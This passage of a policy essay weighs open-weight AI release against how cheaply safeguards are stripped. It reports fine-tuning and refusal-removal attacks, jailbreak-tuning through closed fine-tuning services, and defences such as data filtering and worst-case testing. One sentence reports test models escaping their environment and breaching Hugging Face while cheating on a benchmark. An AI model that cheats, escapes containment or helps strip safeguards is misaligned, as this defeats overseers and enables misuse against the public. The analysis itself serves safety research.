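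The barrier is still low in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run it could run it for longer. They think the scarcity of good training text may be the bigger obstacle. Even the harmless biology text they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and dangerous text would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. They note that a person who can find such a passage can also read it without a model's help. This is more reassuring for simple facts than for technical papers that a novice could not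 follow alone.

Filtering training data also could not have prevented much of what BadLlama did in 2023 in categories such as harassment and misinformation. Writing abuse, falsehoods or scam emails requires general skill and a model that complies, not rare knowledge that a filter could remove. Experiments with filtering toxic text have sometimes produced models that were easier to jailbreak. Filtering is better suited to subjects like weapons biology, where the necessary facts appear in a small share of documents.

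In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called filtering a more robust way to prevent misuse, but judged safeguards for open-weight models immature overall. Two groups have since tried to strengthen filtering, both using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because the models of most concern are far larger.

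Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised another objection to filtering in a Financial Times investigation, republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). He said a filtered model could be "naive" and fail to notice that someone was using it for malicious purposes. Rathi and Radford's results partly address this concern. After refusal training, their filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. However, it was poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could probably teach such a model to avoid a whole subject but not to make fine distinctions within it.

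Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during the original training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model's predictions as good as an unfiltered model's. Suppression tripled the amount that filtering alone required in a model with 113 million weights, and multiplied it by 20 in one with about a billion.

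Even with that increase, the attacker needed only 2.09 million tokens, up from 0.10 million, while the original training used about 20 billion. Plain filtering also failed much sooner here than in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because a model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers well before it can answer questions about them. The two studies' figures measure different things, and neither study tested a model near the size of those that worry governments.

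Developers of biological models already rely on data filtering. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the findings from language models apply to biological models.

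### Stripped models in circulation

None of this helps with models that developers have already published. When Volkov wrote in 2024, a good version of Llama 3 70B without its safety fine-tuning had become public 20 days after the model's release. In May 2026, the maker of an automated tool for removing refusals told the Financial Times that he had removed them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The newspaper used the same tool on Meta's Llama 3.3 and, as The Irish Times reported, needed less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware. The modified model answered questions that the original had refused. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models rigorously before launch.

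The toolmaker also said that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The first number calls for some caution, because 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found roughly 1,500 new stripped models, made by any method, in the four and a half months after the tool appeared. The toolmaker's total covers a longer period and may include repackaged copies. The tool did have a large effect, since the average rose from about 89 new stripped models a month before it appeared to about 338 after.

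The practice was common well before then. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the main public hosting platform. Uploads rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, but the number of users is unknown because one person or automated system can download the same file many times.

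Many of these models are less thoroughly stripped than Palisade's. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. 10a Labs also found 1,643 publicly posted applications built on stripped models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. These shares are rough, because a single language model classified the applications and nobody checked its accuracy. They also describe only what programmers built, not whether anyone used it to commit a crime.

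Open-weight models have meanwhile become much more capable. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes Anthropic's September 2026 tests of GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model. The model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

The hosting platform prohibits models designed for hacking, but that rule does not necessarily cover a model stripped of its safeguards. In October 2026 the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but left similar ones up. In July, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on the platform whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

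Taking down an original has little effect. According to 10a Labs, other users repackage each stripped model an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed formats that run on home computers, and post the copies under separate accounts and on other sites. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 copies that 10a Labs found, so acting against a few redistributors would reach more of the supply than acting against the many people who strip models. This approach also has limits, because one of the three accounts has since disappeared from the platform but copies of the models it posted are still in circulation.

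## What the findings show about harm, and how each side uses them

The case against releasing the weights of powerful models has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards.
2. A developer should therefore judge a released model by what it can do without them.
3. Without safeguards, the model is more dangerous than the alternatives people already have, or its successors soon will be.
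4. Nobody can take a release back.

The 2023 studies showed that safety fine-tuning is cheap to remove, and later tests found the same for newer models. The stripped models kept most of their general ability, which supports judging a model by what it can do without that fine-tuning. But none of the research groups tested whether a stripped model is more dangerous than a search engine or another model. The claim that a release can't be undone needed no experiment, since it follows from how easily people copy files.

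Someone could accept all four steps and still favour release, because the steps leave out its benefits. When Lermen and colleagues announced their results, they encouraged Meta to reconsider its policy of releasing powerful models. They granted that public weights have significant benefits, including for alignment research, but thought the harms of future releases would outweigh them. That judgement relied on a forecast that later models would help people make weapons of mass destruction, which their measurements of Llama 2 could not confirm.

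### Llama 2 at the Senate

The question of added danger came up in Congress a month before Palisade's papers came out. On 13 September 2023, senators led by Chuck Schumer held a closed forum on AI with more than twenty executives and advocates. Meta's chief executive agreed in his opening statement, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards.

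Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a prominent advocate of regulating social media, told the meeting that his team had stripped Llama 2's safety controls in a few hours for $800. He said the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet. This account comes from two anonymous people familiar with the meeting, cited in a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald. The story attributes the demonstration to Harris's team and does not mention Palisade.

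Other accounts differ on the details. In one, the weapon was anthrax and Zuckerberg said a guide was available on YouTube. Harris answered that YouTube has no such guides, and even if it did, they would not match Llama 2's level of detail. A senator who attended remembered the exchange as one of the few moments that caught people's attention. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, a secondhand summary of a Politico story, describes Zuckerberg finding the same information through a Google search while people laughed.

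In these accounts, Zuckerberg denied that removing the safeguards mattered, but not that Harris's team had removed them. Harris's example is alarming only if the instructions were correct and hard to put together by other means. Nobody seems to have checked either condition, which would have meant asking an expert to review the instructions and testing whether a novice got further with them than with a search engine.

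Harris also complained that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'" His objection is to who makes the decision, so it doesn't depend on what information Llama 2 could provide about anthrax. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that open release was fine for some models but might not be for some future ones, and that people would need to evaluate them as they went.

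### Marginal risk and the models to come

In a 2024 policy paper on open-weight models, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made Zuckerberg's point more carefully. They asked for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk these models add beyond that of existing technology. Ladish praised the paper when he spoke to Filan and agreed that anyone evaluating these models should make that comparison. He thought BadLlama was not smart enough to be much help, so he had little basis for claiming that it added much risk.

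He criticized the paper for never discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and so omitting "the most important part". He argued that if developers keep publishing stronger models, someone may eventually use them, or what they learn from studying them, to build a system that acts on its own or improves itself. Even if a developer had trained its own model to be safe, a trailing competitor that obtained the weights would have a reason to remove any safeguard that made the model less powerful.

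Ladish called this a very specific story and acknowledged the awkward question of why the leading companies would not have built AGI first.

This is a good reason to look beyond the misuse of current models, but it doesn't help much in judging a particular release, because it gives no way to tell which model would be too dangerous to release. It also goes beyond what the 2023 results support. Refusing to write a threatening email is a much simpler property than reliably pursuing the aims of one's makers. Evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals suggests, but does not show, that it would also remove deeper forms of alignment, if anyone had managed to build them.

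Ladish thought some kinds of misuse were much easier to predict than others. Few people both want to carry out a biological attack and are able to. He suggested that language models, perhaps combined with other tools, could multiply the number of capable people by ten, which might matter a great deal even if the starting number is small. Ransomware is already a large criminal industry. He was confident that these criminals would use AI wherever it helped them, and unsure only how much it would help.

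### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Qi and colleagues' work gave defenders of openness a different argument, which Peter Henderson, a co-author, set out in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023). GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, had lost its safeguards for about the same cost and effort as Llama 2-Chat. Henderson concluded that a closed model that customers can fine-tune poses risks closer to those of an open one, and advised policymakers to look at how a developer provides access instead of framing the debate as open versus closed.

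The two models were about equally easy to attack, but OpenAI kept control over its model's training and customers, while Meta had no control over a downloaded copy of Llama. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) ranks hosted fine-tuning as riskier than ordinary paid access but less risky than open weights. The company's view is unusually useful because it both publishes models and sells fine-tuning as a service, though it has a commercial interest in both.

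Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that fine-tuning through closed companies' services could produce models without safeguards, despite the companies' controls. Henderson's point is therefore still a good answer to anyone who assumes that keeping the weights private is enough.

Defenders of openness can also point out that the safety research depended on open weights. Thinking Machines Lab notes that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could examine open-weight models directly. It proposes giving vetted researchers access to a model's internals before a public release. That would keep part of the benefit, but the developer would choose who examines its work.

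### The NTIA report of July 2024

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered many of these arguments in its 2024 report on open weights. Its chapter *Public Safety* cites BadLlama as evidence that people can strip a model's safety features cheaply. It also cites a 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues on the risks of open-sourcing highly capable models for the claim that the protections available to a closed model do not work reliably on an open one. NTIA draws on the same report to show that attackers can use open models to find weaknesses in closed ones, since a jailbreak discovered on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

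NTIA agreed that nobody can feasibly reverse a release, but not that the models of the time added much danger. It wrote that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. Information may not be the main obstacle, because producing the pathogen or chemical also takes expertise and laboratory equipment. NTIA called the marginal risk for hacking unclear. Attackers could already download capable tools for free, and NTIA thought models might help most with phishing and similar deception in the near term.

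NTIA stated its conclusion about weapons more firmly than its evidence allowed. In the same chapter, it wrote that the comparison between open models and other sources of information "remains unclear" and called for more research. It also warned that future models could pose weapons risks, especially if they reason better over many steps or learn from confidential data.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighs three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the field while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time", but wanted the government to keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later. Defenders of open release can fairly cite this as a finding that cheap removal of safeguards did not justify limits in 2024. It is much weaker support for releasing the more capable models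 of two years later, because the advice depended on what models could do at the time.

The *Public Safety* chapter also quotes a warning from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about the limits of leaving dangerous abilities out of a model. Less than a month after Evo, the forerunner of Evo 2, was released, someone fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Removing refusals only gives users access to abilities the model already has, while this kind of fine-tuning adds abilities the developer withheld.

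### What models can do without their safeguards

A developer who wants to know how dangerous a release could become therefore has to do more than remove the model's safety training. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, describes a worst-case fine-tuning test of its gpt-oss models. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, while letting it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code in contests to break into a practice system.

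Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

This is much better evidence about danger than a refusal rate, because OpenAI measured performance on relevant tasks and tried to improve it. But OpenAI tested its own product against its own threshold, and someone with better data or more computing power might get further. Comparing each release with existing open models also has a weakness that no single test can fix, because each release raises the baseline for the next. A long series of slight increases could pass every time and add up to a large one.

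FAR.AI, a safety research group, has measured how the danger that refusals conceal changes with size. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only*, tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights. They removed the safeguards in two ways, one of which was fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then scored each model before and after:

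$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the model answers correctly. Compliance is how readily it answers dangerous requests. The researchers made these by rewriting some of the questions to be open-ended. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores.

Suppose a large model gets 70% of the questions right, and removing its safety fine-tuning raises its compliance from 5% to 95%. Its score, which is accuracy times compliance, rises from 0.035 to 0.665, a gap of 0.63. For a small model that gets 40% right, the same change in compliance produces a gap of 0.36.

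Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap between the published and stripped models widened with size. Since the stripped models complied at high rates, this is probably mostly because larger models know more. The result strengthens the case for testing models without their safeguards, because the published version of a larger model is a worse guide to what a misuser could get from it. It is weaker evidence of danger, because picking the right answer from a list is far easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work, and the researchers did not compare the models with a search engine.

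Thinking Machines Lab used several of these methods before it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. It ran its own tests and a worst-case fine-tuning study, and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested the model's abilities in weapons and hacking. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the tests included versions of the model with refusals suppressed. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models.

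That conclusion doesn't show that Inkling is safe, because if existing models were already dangerous, an equally dangerous new model would pass. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that not advancing the frontier of dangerous ability is "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. Inkling's size makes casual misuse somewhat harder, since even the compressed version needs at least 600 GB of memory on specialised chips, although people can rent these.

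The strongest Chinese open-weight models matter more here because they set much of the standard for comparison. The model card includes results for three of them with their safeguards intact. All three had refusal scores above 98% on StrongREJECT. On FORTRESS, which uses prompts designed to get around safeguards, GLM 5.2 scored 71.3%, Kimi K2.6 65.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%, compared with 78.0% for Inkling. These scores measure the protection that is lost when safety fine-tuning is removed, so they are of little use for estimating what a determined misuser could do.

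Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 are more informative because they measured hacking ability directly. But Anthropic separately tested whether the stripped version would comply, so there is some doubt about how well a stripped copy would perform.

Closed models give a rough idea of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. Thinking Machines Lab cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, across every major operating system and browser, and written working exploits without human guidance. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, one of comparable ability should appear between October 2026 and April 2027. The claim that stripped models will soon be dangerous is therefore much more plausible for hacking than it was in 2023. Whether they would add much danger overall also depends on how much defenders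 can do with the same tools.

### The dispute in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would do little about models stripped of their safety fine-tuning, because criminals could still download them.

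Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft counts more than 270 signatories, including Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", namely that a developer loses control of the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They do not say directly that modification can remove a model's refusals.

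Supporters of open weights argue that prohibition would be the wrong response. They say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that closed models can also suffer breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot see. They compare open weights to open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison holds for flaws that hurt a model's own users, who have good reason to install a fix, but it fails for refusals because the people they are meant to stop will keep the version without them.

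The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which avoids restricting useful models because of speculation. But if a released model turns out to be very dangerous, its harm will be demonstrated only after it is too late to withdraw the model.

Nvidia responded more directly to the point about safeguards. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), it acknowledged attempts to weaken the safeguards of open models but said such risks are "not unique to open systems". In an example from that month, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The breach did not depend on published weights, but it does not refute the argument that a developer can correct or withdraw a closed model afterwards.

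Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the wider debate on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thought this danger was the same whether or not they published the weights. This concern does not depend on the removal of safeguards.

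Dario Amodei wrote that open-weight models pose risks because it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to them or monitor their use (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). He wanted mandatory safety testing for every model, open or closed, before release. For an open-weight model, such a test would mean little unless it covered a version with its safety fine-tuning removed, and preferably one trained for dangerous tasks as well. He also favoured export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, 2026).

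Amodei and the signatories therefore both opposed a ban. Amodei disputes the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*). They may also disagree about compulsory testing. The signatories support rigorous evaluation and oppose "premature restrictions", but they don't say whether a required test would count as one. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that open models make more valuable.

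In late July, the Trump administration and Congress were still deciding how to respond to Kimi K3. NTIA's advice from two years earlier allowed for either choice.

Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they publish them, and some have begun to delay publication. Thinking Machines Lab announced its next model on 5 November in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). At first it offered the model only through its own service, and it planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. A week is a short time to discover how people might misuse a model, but the company could still decide to withhold the weights during that time.
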